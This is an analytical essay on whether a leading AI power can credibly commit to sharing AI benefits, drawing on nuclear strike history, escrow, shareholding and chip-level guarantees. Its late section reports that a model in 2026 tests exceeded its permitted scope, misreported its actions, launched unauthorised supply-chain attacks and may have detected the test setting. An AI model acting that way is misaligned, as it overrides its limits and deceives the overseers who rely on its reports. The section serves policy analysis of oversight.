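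That judgement held up well. President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after the test, and the two countries began to cooperate against the Soviet Union. Fuhrmann cites a study of more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001, which found that nuclear-armed states were no more likely than others to get what they demanded. This should reassure a laggard, whose main fear in the bargaining model is that a stronger rival will dictate terms. But a nuclear threat over a minor demand is hard to believe, and an AI leader could make much more believable threats, such as cutting off a service or disabling a network.

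The United States came closer to attacking North Korea in 1994. William Perry, then the defence secretary, later wrote that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war" to stop its nuclear programme. Instead the two governments made a deal that was partly a promise to share technology. The United States and its allies would supply reactors for electricity, and North Korea would stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The deal collapsed after 2002, with the reactors unfinished and each side accusing the other of cheating. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

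### Osirak

Osirak, a research reactor that France supplied to Iraq for peaceful purposes, was subject to international inspection. Iranian jets damaged it slightly in 1980, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and used them. Inspections had not reassured Begin's government, which assumed the worst of a state Israel had fought.

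The 1981 raid on Osirak both slowed Iraq's nuclear effort and spurred it on, according to the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer. Before the raid, Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb without having firmly decided to build one. Afterwards Saddam started a secret weapons programme. France refused further help, so Iraq had to enrich uranium, a slower and harder method than the one Osirak might have offered. The programme was badly run, but a decade later it was close to producing a weapon. American bombing in the 1991 Gulf War missed some facilities because the Americans didn't know about them. Inspectors dismantled the programme after Iraq's defeat.

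An attack can therefore speed up the programme it was meant to delay. Suppose a programme needs six more years at its present pace, and an attack destroys four years' work. It now needs ten years at the old pace, but if the government responds by doubling the pace, the programme will finish in five.

An AI leader might be less able to respond this way, since it would already be racing. However, if private companies were doing most of the AI development, an attack could persuade their government to take over, spend much more and hide the results.

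The attack on Syria in 2007 worked better. Syria had one unfinished reactor, built with North Korean help. After the raid, Syria bulldozed the remains and never replaced the reactor.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran was a much harder target. Fuhrmann and Kreps pointed out in 2012 that it had spread its programme over many sites, might have secret ones, and had enough experts of its own to rebuild quickly. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium, but Iran replaced them within months.

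They also thought an attack less likely because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. That changed in 2024, when the two countries exchanged air and missile strikes. On 13 June 2025 Israel began a twelve-day bombing campaign in which it also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. The United States joined on 22 June and bombed three major nuclear sites. This sequence fits their finding that attacks are more likely between countries that have fought before.

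American officials disagreed about how long the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear programme. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months. In July 2025 the Pentagon's spokesman put it at one to two years, probably closer to two. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said that Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things, since restarting a few centrifuges takes much less time than rebuilding an industry.

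The delay also depends on what happened to the uranium Iran had already enriched. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade* puts the stockpile at 440.9 kg at 60% purity, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. Weapons normally use uranium of about 90% purity, but enriching natural uranium to 60% takes roughly 99% of the work needed to get there. If Iran can recover the material, a small hidden plant could enrich it to weapons grade.

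Nobody outside Iran has been able to verify the state of its nuclear programme. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the campaign and later let inspectors into undamaged sites only, and the United Nations reimposed sanctions. Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reported that talks between Washington and Tehran ended on 26 February without a deal. The United States and Israel resumed bombing Iran within days. Talks to end that war focused on reopening the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil route, according to JNS's *IAEA ‘can’t provide any information’ on Tehran’s enriched uranium*. Years earlier, Fuhrmann had listed the closure of the strait as a possible consequence of attacking Iran.

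By November 2026 the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared the plant in 2025 but never let inspectors in. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reported that the agency didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

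The June 2025 strikes delayed large-scale production by destroying or badly damaging Iran's other enrichment plants. But the IAEA's latest estimate of Iran's uranium stockpile dates from the day the bombing began, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Any agreement would now have to begin with a search for the uranium. A laggard that attacked a leader's AI programme might have the same problem if it later wanted a deal, because the leader would have good reason to hide what it rebuilt.

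### Data centres as targets

Israel had to hit one building in Iraq, but the American AI industry has hundreds of sites. If the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, as 80,000 Hours estimates, China would have to destroy about 94% of it to make the two countries equal. Destroying a tenth of it would cause only a short delay. If progress depended only on computing power, ten months' work would then take about eleven.

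In the war of 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March, and another landed near one in Bahrain and damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* calls this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud company. Banks and payment firms in the Gulf reported disruption. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work. Amazon declined to comment on that claim.

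Amazon groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three separate zones, so that if one zone fails, the others can take over. The drones knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates, and the third could not replace both. Associated Press' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reported that the disruption stayed local and that Amazon told customers to move their work elsewhere. Repairs were slow, and the sites were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

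A few drones can close a data centre for half a year without doing the company that owns it much harm, because ordinary cloud customers can move to spare capacity in other regions. But a laboratory training its largest model might not find enough spare chips, so an attack on the few biggest sites could delay that model by months.

During the Second World War the Allies repeatedly attacked a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which they saw as the bottleneck in Germany's nuclear programme. In November 1943 their aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it but set production back by only a few months. The closest equivalent bottleneck in AI is chipmaking, since factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' volume, Karl Mueller includes chip factories, power supplies and researchers among the possible targets. Destroying the Taiwanese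 factories would cut off new chips, but the leader would keep those it had already installed, and the attack would probably start a war.

### What survives an attack

A finished AI model is like Iran's enriched uranium because most of the work has already gone into it and it is small enough to hide. The model is also much easier to copy. If the leader keeps ten copies in different places and its rival has an independent 90% chance of destroying each one, the rival has only a 35% chance of destroying all ten. With twenty copies, that chance falls to 12%.

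The leader would still need chips to run the model, so attacks on data centres would limit how much it could use the surviving copies. But the training methods would also survive, because thousands of people understand how to train large models, and killing researchers, as Israel did in Iran, would remove only a fraction of that knowledge. An attack that secretly corrupted the model might do more damage than one that destroyed it, because the leader would keep using the corrupted version.

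### What a rival can see

In the same volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast nuclear technology, which needs recognisable facilities that serve few other purposes, with AI, whose civilian and military uses are often identical. Large data centres are hard to hide, so a laggard would know which sites to attack, even if it couldn't tell what they were running.

Nuclear programmes were often ambiguous too. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Begin's government dealt with the uncertainty by assuming that Osirak was part of a weapons programme. A suspicious laggard could make the same assumption about almost any large data centre, and the leader would find it harder to prove otherwise.

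### Nuclear-armed targets

The United States and China already have nuclear weapons, unlike Iraq, Syria or Iran. Governments have considered attacking the nuclear facilities of nuclear-armed states, as the Soviet Union did with China's in 1969, but have nearly always held back. Fuhrmann mentions one exception, Iraq's missile attack on Israel's reactor in 1991, which missed by a long way. So there is almost no precedent for the strikes that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would ultimately rely on.

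Nuclear weapons don't prevent every attack, however. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to hit airfields where Russia kept nuclear-capable bombers. Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, so it had less to lose from escalation than China or the United States would have in peacetime.

The leader's data centres may also be in countries without nuclear weapons. Iran attacked an American company's buildings in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and may have expected a weaker response than if it had attacked American soil. A leader that shares AI by building data centres abroad, as American companies have done in the Gulf, gives its rivals easier targets.

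### When to strike

A nuclear weapons programme has a fairly clear end point, because a bomb needs a known quantity of uranium or plutonium and a test is hard to conceal. The risk of attack tends to rise as a state approaches that point and to drop sharply once it has the weapon. AI has no comparable threshold, as critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction pointed out, so neither the leader nor its rivals would know when the leader had become safe from attack.

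Israel's peacetime strikes on Iraq and Syria came well before either country could build a bomb. This early timing is partly why the strikes caused any delay, but it also made them harder to justify in law, because the threat wasn't imminent. A laggard that attacked an AI programme equally early would have little evidence of a threat, and there would still be time to reach an agreement instead.

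## Which political and economic arrangements could make a promise to share credible?

A laggard that decides not to attack still needs a reason to believe that the leader will share. Most proposed arrangements would make the leader lose something if it broke its word. To judge them, we need to know who could impose that loss, how much it would hurt, and whether it would still hurt once the leader was dominant.

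### Four kinds of costly signal

Governments often accept a cost to try to show that they mean what they say. Patell and Guest sort these costs into four kinds: sunk costs and tied hands, which Fearon described in 1997, and installment costs and reducible costs, which Quek (2020) added in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. The kinds differ in when the government pays and whether it can avoid or recover the cost by keeping its word.

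| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Does keeping its word save it the cost? | Example for a promise to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | A gift of medicine during the race |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Upkeep of an agency to distribute the benefits |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes | A deposit that it gets back if it shares |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | A public pledge that would embarrass it if it didn't share |

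In Quek's experiments, sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands made a signal more believable only when the cost was high, but reducible costs helped even when it was low. This suggests that deposits could help make a promise to share credible. However, this research is mostly about threats to fight, made by states that will still have to deal with each other afterwards. A promise from a state that may soon be dominant is harder to believe.

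### Why expensive gifts prove little

Suppose dominance would be worth 100 to the leader, which has promised the laggard 20 of that, and an attack now would leave the leader with 50. Without an attack, a leader that intends to keep its promise expects to end up with 80, so it would give up as much as 30 to prevent one. A leader that intends to cheat expects 100, so it would give up as much as 50.

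The laggard therefore learns nothing from a gift that costs the leader 25, because an honest or a dishonest leader would make it. It should worry if the gift costs 40, because only a dishonest leader would find that worthwhile. Sunk costs could reveal an honest leader only if it feared war so much more than a dishonest one that it would pay more to avoid it.

Patell and Guest prove a similar result for a promise not to attack, and show that installment costs fail for the same reason. The leader bears these costs whatever it does, so they don't change what it wants to do once it is dominant. *Costly signaling in autocracy* reaches a related conclusion about rulers who face a revolt. In its model, giving citizens money can't show how willing a ruler is to use violence, but a display of force might.

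With reducible costs and tied hands, the leader escapes the cost by keeping its word. A large enough cost makes even a dishonest leader share, so the laggard doesn't have to work out whether the leader is honest. Governments usually tie their hands through public pledges, but because of the power-shift problem, the penalty for breaking a pledge may hardly affect a dominant leader. A deposit has the advantage that the leader has already handed it over.

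### Escrow

In an escrow, a third party holds something valuable until its owner has done what it promised. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place money, other assets or computing power in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its commitments. This would also reduce the type-shift problem, since a later, greedier government would lose as much by breaking the commitments as the government that made them.

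The deposit has to be worth more to the leader than everything it would save by cheating. With the discount factor of 0.9 used before, paying 20 a year forever costs 200 in today's terms. If the leader gains 100 a year from AI, the deposit must be worth more than two years of those gains. The leader won't have that much to deposit until AI has made it rich, and by then it may see no reason to deposit anything. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. But a government seems unlikely to value even the Declaration of Independence enough to give away a fifth of its AI gains to get it back.

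Another problem is when to return the deposit. If the leader gets it back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and cheat the next day. Patell and Guest's most promising answer is to keep AI chips in a country that the leader doesn't control. The leader could use the chips remotely for as long as it kept its promise, so the escrow would never have to end. If it broke the promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. If the chips earned the leader 25 a year and the promised share cost 20, the leader would do better to keep sharing.

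But chips soon become obsolete. Suppose a quarter of the leader's computing power is abroad, its capacity at home doubles every year, and the leader stops sending new chips. After three years, only 4% of its computing power is abroad, and losing that share would do it little harm. The agreement would therefore have to treat a missed shipment as a breach while the older chips were still worth seizing.

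The choice of host is difficult too. If the laggard hosts the chips, it may be tempted to seize them even if the leader has done nothing wrong. A small neutral country would have less use for them, but it might not dare to punish the most powerful state in the world. The leader could also take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy them as soon as it saw the leader attack another country, so the leader would have to strike both countries at the same time. This is a good answer for a promise not to attack, but it is less convincing for a promise to share, because the host would have to decide whether a late or disappointing payment justified destroying such valuable chips.

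The closest recent test is not very encouraging. Russia kept much of its central bank's reserves abroad, and Western governments froze about $300 billion of them after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The risk of losing the money hadn't stopped the invasion. Russia's foreign minister said afterwards that nobody had expected the freeze, so a forfeit that both sides had agreed to in writing might have been a stronger deterrent. The reserves were also a by-product of trade, and their size was unrelated to the value of keeping a promise.

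### The Windfall Clause

Companies may collect most of the profits from AI, so some proposals would bind them instead of governments. *The Windfall Clause* (2019), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, suggests that AI companies commit in advance to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. The money would go to humanity broadly, and especially to people harmed by the technology.

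A company may be willing to sign early because it probably won't have to pay. Suppose it promises half of any yearly profits above 1% of world output (roughly $1.2 trillion) and sees a 1% chance of earning $5.2 trillion. The promise would cost it $2 trillion in that case, but its expected cost today is only 1% of that, or $20 billion. If the company does become that profitable, it will have a very strong reason to try to avoid paying.

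A court in the company's own country could enforce the clause if the contract were properly drafted, and even a very rich company can't overrule a court. Unlike foreign aid, the payments wouldn't need yearly approval from Congress. In these respects the clause is stronger than a government's promise to share or OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, which OpenAI could negotiate away.

The clause is weak because the company's government could tax the windfall before the company gave it away, forbid payments to a rival or pass a law that cancelled the contract. Courts would usually have to accept such a law. The clause therefore protects outsiders only from the company's greed, and a dominant state that intervened would lose little except some investors' confidence. A rival that gave up its AI programme would also want a definite sum and a right to claim it, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues had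 a general gift in mind. They describe the clause as a way to stimulate debate and do not claim that it solves every problem.

### Foreign shareholders

Foreigners could instead own part of the companies. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares worldwide, including to rival governments. He mentions a possible limit of 20% for any one country. In one version, governments would help a single American company gain a big lead, partly by restricting its competitors' access to chips. The company would lead first and then share, giving foreign shareholders dividends and votes instead of aid.

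A laggard that bought such shares would be insuring itself against losing the race, because the shares would be worth most if the leader won. But if investors already expected the company to build AGI, the shares would be expensive, and a poor country could afford very few. Some shares would also carry many more votes than others, and Bostrom suggests that sales of these might be limited to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

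Bostrom chose shares because laws and customs protecting property are old and well tested, while a new institution for AGI would have no track record. He also thinks powerful shareholders in many countries, including the United States, would have personal reasons to defend the company's property rights. The American government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. Some data centres would be abroad, where host governments could seize them as a last resort.

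American owners would defend their own shares but might not defend Chinese ones. Governments have often treated foreign owners differently from domestic ones. The United States seized the German company Bayer's American business during the First World War and sold it in 1918. In peacetime, a 2024 US law required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the American market.

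A government can also take the profits without seizing the shares. Suppose the company earns 1,000 a year, the tax on profits is 20%, and the laggard owns a fifth of the company. The laggard receives 160. If the leader raises the tax to 80%, the laggard receives 40. The leader can return the extra revenue to its own citizens so that domestic investors don't complain.

The promised protections therefore depend mostly on the leader's courts and legislature. If the leader broke them, it would lose future foreign investment, which matters a great deal to a company still raising money for chips but much less once its AI systems pay for everything. The data centres abroad are a better safeguard, provided that their host countries are willing to act and the centres don't become obsolete. Bostrom calls his model "very imperfect" and defends it mainly by arguing that even shares the leader might one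 day confiscate are better than a national project in which foreigners own nothing.

### Knowledge in exchange for restraint

The leader could also share as it goes along, so that neither side ever has to trust the other with much. Stafford and Trager (2022) analysed one such pact in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. In their model, two states do AI research, and either state's research can cause accidents that hurt both. Each discovery brings some immediate benefit, and one will eventually produce transformative AI, but neither state knows which. The first state to make that discovery gains a lasting benefit, and the other suffers a lasting loss.

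Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one of its older discoveries, so the laggard stays the same distance behind. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard resumes its research, the pact ends and they race.

The laggard can enforce this pact by threatening to race again, and the threat stays credible because the laggard never falls further behind. Paying the laggard to stay out while keeping discoveries secret would not preserve that threat. If a laggard five discoveries behind were too far back to race, the leader would stop paying once its lead reached five. Expecting this, the laggard would start racing again when it was four behind. The leader, expecting that in turn, would stop paying when it was three ahead, and the same reasoning rules out payment at every earlier stage. Stafford and Trager find that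 this happens when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still a long way off. If discoveries are slow, payment can work, and in some cases it is the only kind of deal that does.

A pact to share may hold only when the lead is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, it works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the laggard prefers to race because it might win. If the leader is three or more ahead, it prefers to keep its discoveries because the laggard is not much of a threat. Higher stakes can make a deal easier, since a leader with more to lose will share even when its rival is further behind. A coalition that builds a long lead before offering to share could easily find that sharing is no longer in its interest.

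Neither state needs perfect information about the other. For some parameter values in the model, the pact survives even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one at fixed intervals instead.

Stafford and Trager see the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a historical example. The first American and Soviet plans only restricted the spread of weapons. Governments that could soon have built a bomb objected to giving up that option for nothing, and the superpowers then added a promise to share civilian technology. They made this concession while those governments still had a credible alternative, as the model predicts. But not all historians see the treaty as this kind of trade.

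In the model, the pact ends with the discovery of transformative AI. The leader does not share the discovery, and neither state can act afterwards. The pact can therefore pay the laggard before dominance, but it gives the leader no reason to share afterwards. How much this helps depends on how long the race lasts. With a discount factor of 0.9, a yearly payment that stops after ten years is worth 65% of one that never stops, while one that stops after two years is worth only 19%. The laggard could therefore receive most of what it wants in advance if dominance is a decade away, but would still have to rely on a promise for most of it if dominance is two years away.

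### Giving away power

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson asked why rich elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave poorer people the vote, knowing that voters would tax them. They argue that the poor could sometimes threaten revolution, but only for a while. The rich couldn't make a promise of higher spending believable, because they could break it once the unrest ended. The vote gave the poor power that lasted after the threat had passed. Earl Grey, the prime minister whose government passed Britain's Reform Act of 1832, said he was reforming to prevent a revolution.

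Suppose the poor will stay quiet if they expect an average of 20 a year, and the rich can hand over at most 60 in any year but pay only when they feel threatened. If the threat returns every second year, the poor can expect up to 30 a year on average, so they can accept a promise of money. If it returns once in ten years, they can expect at most 6, and only the vote will satisfy them.

The theory oddly implies that people who are often able to rebel need the vote less. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why Germany, with its well-organised workers, built an early welfare state without giving parliament control of the government. Some historians give more weight to competition between parties. The British Conservatives who extended the vote in 1867, for example, were also trying to outdo the Liberals.

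A laggard facing a dominant AI power would have no later chance to force it to keep its promises, so payments alone would not satisfy the laggard. It would need some lasting power, and the right to vote on how the leader uses its AI may not be enough. British voters shared courts and an army with the people who had given them the vote. Even within a single country, though, voters can lose their power, as they did several times in Latin America when elites took it back by military coup. A foreign government with a vote over models in the leader's data centres would depend on the leader to count that vote. Chips, copies of the models and weapons on the laggard's own territory would be harder to take away, but the leader might be unwilling to hand them over.

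Several countries could avoid part of this difficulty by building AGI together, so that no single state had to hand over power afterwards. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligence, tentatively favours such a project over other realistic options. It considers a limited coalition more feasible than a project led by the United Nations, but less likely to include China. The more feasible project would therefore reassure the leader's allies but might exclude China, the rival with the most reason to worry.

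### Outside guarantors

Political scientist Barbara Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) reported that 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended through negotiation, but only 20% of civil wars did. Walter attributed the difference to a commitment problem. She argued that a civil war settlement usually requires fighters to disarm and give up the territory they hold, which leaves them at the mercy of the other side, whatever the settlement says. Negotiations succeeded when an outside power guaranteed the terms and usually failed without a guarantee. Outsiders may have preferred to help where peace was already likely, so the guarantees probably explain only part of this difference.

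Zimbabwe's 1979 settlement shows how guarantees can protect both sides and how they can expire. Britain took charge of the country during the transition, and Commonwealth soldiers monitored camps where the guerrillas gathered with their weapons, so the guerrillas didn't have to disarm first. The white minority, which was about to lose power, received 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house of parliament for at least seven years. Parliament abolished those seats in 1987, after the seven years had ended.

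An AI agreement could copy the careful timing if the laggard kept its paused programme intact until the leader had delivered part of the promised benefits. Finding a guarantor would be much harder. The outside powers in Walter's cases could usually overpower either side or at least penalise cheating heavily, and no outsider could do either to a dominant AI power.

A guarantor also has to be willing to act. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and the United States, Britain and Russia gave it assurances about its security and borders. Russia broke them in 2014 by seizing Crimea. The United States and Britain did not fight to defend Ukraine, and the assurances did not oblige them to.

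### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

As MacAskill and Moorhouse argue, a deal is easier to reach while both sides might still lose. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) calculates how much a deal is worth at different odds. Suppose the winner of the race will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each side cares mostly about the order of magnitude, so going from 10 to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 1,000. At even odds, each would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the gamble, which leaves 9,800 for them to bargain over. The table gives rounded figures for other odds.

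| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the laggard would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 3 | 6,000 |
| 95% | 6,300 | 2 | 3,700 |
| 99% | 9,100 | 1 | 900 |

The leader would accept an equal split until its chance of winning reached about 92%. A deal is possible even when both sides are overconfident. If each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each will still accept about 630 units.

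Waiting reduces the expected gains from a deal. Suppose the leader's chance is 90% today and will soon turn out to be either 81% or 99%, with equal odds. The gains from a deal will then be about 8,300 or 900, an average of 4,600, compared with 6,000 now. The leader may still be tempted to wait for a stronger position, but the laggard can offer it a larger share to sign today.

These large gains depend on how governments value power. If value rises with the square root of resources instead, the amount left to bargain over at even odds falls to about 4,900. A government that wants every additional unit as much as the last gains nothing from the insurance, so it has no reason to prefer a deal to a gamble. This makes the leaders who would be most dangerous after winning the hardest to interest in a deal.

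Signing early doesn't by itself give the winner a reason to share. Forethought acknowledges this and suggests several remedies. The two sides could grow in step, so that neither could win by a single act of cheating and each could respond to small violations. They could merge some of their institutions, as European states did after the Second World War, or build a joint force to police the agreement. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not. Uncertainty about who will win helps because each side can still refuse to go ahead unless the other accepts such controls.

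Governments might also sign too early, before they understood what they were giving away. Forethought compares this to Russia in the 1990s, where people received vouchers for shares of the national wealth and most sold them almost at once for very little. A shorter-term agreement would limit such mistakes. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what the continent's resources were worth. But when an AI agreement came up for renewal, the stronger side could demand better terms, so both sides would have a reason to resume racing before it expired.

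## Could the AI systems and chips themselves enforce the promise?

Treaties, deposits and foreign shareholders leave the leader free to break its word if it accepts the consequences. Some researchers want to build the promise into the technology, so that the leader's own AI would not help it cheat. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that makes betrayal impossible, or nearly so. A rival that was sure of such a guarantee would no longer need to judge whether the leader's present and future governments could be trusted.

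Patell and Guest divide these guarantees into limits on what AI systems can do (their capabilities) and limits on what they will do when asked (their propensities). A capability limit might leave a model unable to design new weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. Developers would have to remove such skills deliberately, because the skills tend to appear as a by-product of general improvements in models. Under a propensity limit, the model keeps the skill but refuses to use it, even if its own government orders it to.

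Both kinds of limit prevent actions, so they suit a promise not to attack. But stopping a model from designing weapons doesn't make the leader share medicine. To enforce sharing, the technology has to put some of the benefits outside the leader's control, or shut something down when the benefits aren't delivered.

### Models that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) that obey the government using them unless an order would breach a particular treaty. *Mind The Gap* (2026) says that before acting, such an agent would spend some computing time looking for possible breaches, then decide whether its goal or next action was legal.

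The proposal extends law-following AI, which O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call a "plausibly desirable" form of the technology. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains the legal reasoning behind it. Human agents must obey the law whatever their employers want, so that employers can't profit by having others break it for them. Employers could get around this rule by using AI agents that had no such duty.

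The more military and intelligence work a state gives to AI agents, the more their refusal would matter. A government whose agents refused to attack a rival's power grid might not have enough skilled people to do it. But treaties are often vague, and the leader would want its agents to interpret them in its favor. Truman and Attlee disagreed within months about what "full and effective cooperation" meant. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider having agents apply the standard international rules for interpreting treaties, or setting up a special tribunal for disputes.

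They also list the difficulty of enforcing promises to share AI's benefits over time as an obstacle to AI treaties, and suggest that a treaty could require AI agents to take some actions as well as refrain from others. For instance, an agent in charge of the leader's foreign payments could refuse to process a budget that left out the laggard's share. But the government could give the job to a clerk instead, since withholding a payment doesn't require advanced AI, as some attacks may. Treaty-following AI is therefore much better suited to enforcing an assurance not to attack than a promise to share.

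Patell and Guest suggest a simpler version, which is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model spec, the document that sets out how a developer wants its model to behave. The government could add audits whenever someone removed the clause, strict limits on who could use a version without it, and a public process for changing it. These steps would make betrayal slower and easier to notice, but not impossible. A coalition would also have to decide what counts as interference. A model that respected China's sovereignty could hardly advise dissidents on how to topple the Chinese government, as Amodei hopes AI will do.

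Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can cheaply train it to stop refusing requests. The leader would hold the weights, so its rival would need proof that the model had the right limits to begin with and that nobody had changed them since.

### Whether models stay within limits

Evidence from 2026 suggests that developers can't yet make their models obey limits reliably, even when they want to. OpenAI cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back, and in some tests gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. The model also used outside tools when this was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

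The same model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, finds it difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it persist through obstacles. Governments would face the same trade-off because they would want military agents that don't give up easily.

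Tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, bear more directly on treaty-following AI. In simulations, the model carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others use, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly identified an action as out of bounds in its reasoning but went ahead anyway because the action seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it. Treaty-following AI depends on an agent refusing once it has recognised a breach. *Mind The Gap* treats that assumption as a technical gap, and it did not hold in those runs.

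The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it detected the simulation. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, so the trend across models depends on the test. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

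A rival would need very high reliability, because a government can repeat an order. If a model refuses a forbidden request 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, a government that asks 300 times has a 95% chance that the model will comply at least once. OpenAI was also trying to make its models obey, while a treaty clause would have to withstand an owner trying to remove it. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* quotes OpenAI's view that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it, which is mildly encouraging, but a rival would have had to rely on OpenAI to report them.

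### Rules inside the chips

Chips may be easier to bind than models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that can monitor all data entering and leaving the chip. The second processor could certify, for example, that a developer had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing anything else about the model. It could also block computations that broke an agreed rule. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, the processor would erase the secret keys that make its certificates believable, and could permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. Changing the rules could require electronic signatures from several governments, so that no single government could drop a rule.

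*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a companion report, distinguishes sovereignty guarantees, which assure other states that a leader's AI won't threaten their security, from balance-of-power guarantees, which stop the leader from getting too far ahead. A leader would much rather give a sovereignty guarantee, because it could keep its advantage. A laggard has reason to hold out for a balance-of-power guarantee while it still has leverage. If it accepts a ban on the dangerous weapons foreseeable today, it may be too far behind to catch up by the time someone invents one that nobody foresaw.

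Aarne and Petrie describe several ways to keep the balance, including a rule that blocks the use of a new model until its developer has shared it with certain other countries. Such a rule would be technically difficult without a trusted third party to hold the model, so they expect states to enforce sharing by other means, perhaps with the recipient paying a market price.

The leader could also install a copy of its model on secure chips that the laggard controls. The laggard could use the model privately, and the leader could not take it back. The leader would know that the laggard could not copy the model or remove its safeguards. This would solve much of the problem with monitored access, which a leader can cut off whenever it likes. However, the guarantee covers only models that the leader has already handed over. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months,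 a two-year-old copy will manage tasks only a sixty-fourth as long as the newest model can.

A third possibility is to give each side a veto. Each side's chips would need a licence that the other side renewed regularly, so either could disable much of the other's AI computing power by refusing to renew the licence. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use the veto often. They see it as leverage for a lagging state that wants the leader to slow down or share technology, and compare it to a less explosive version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

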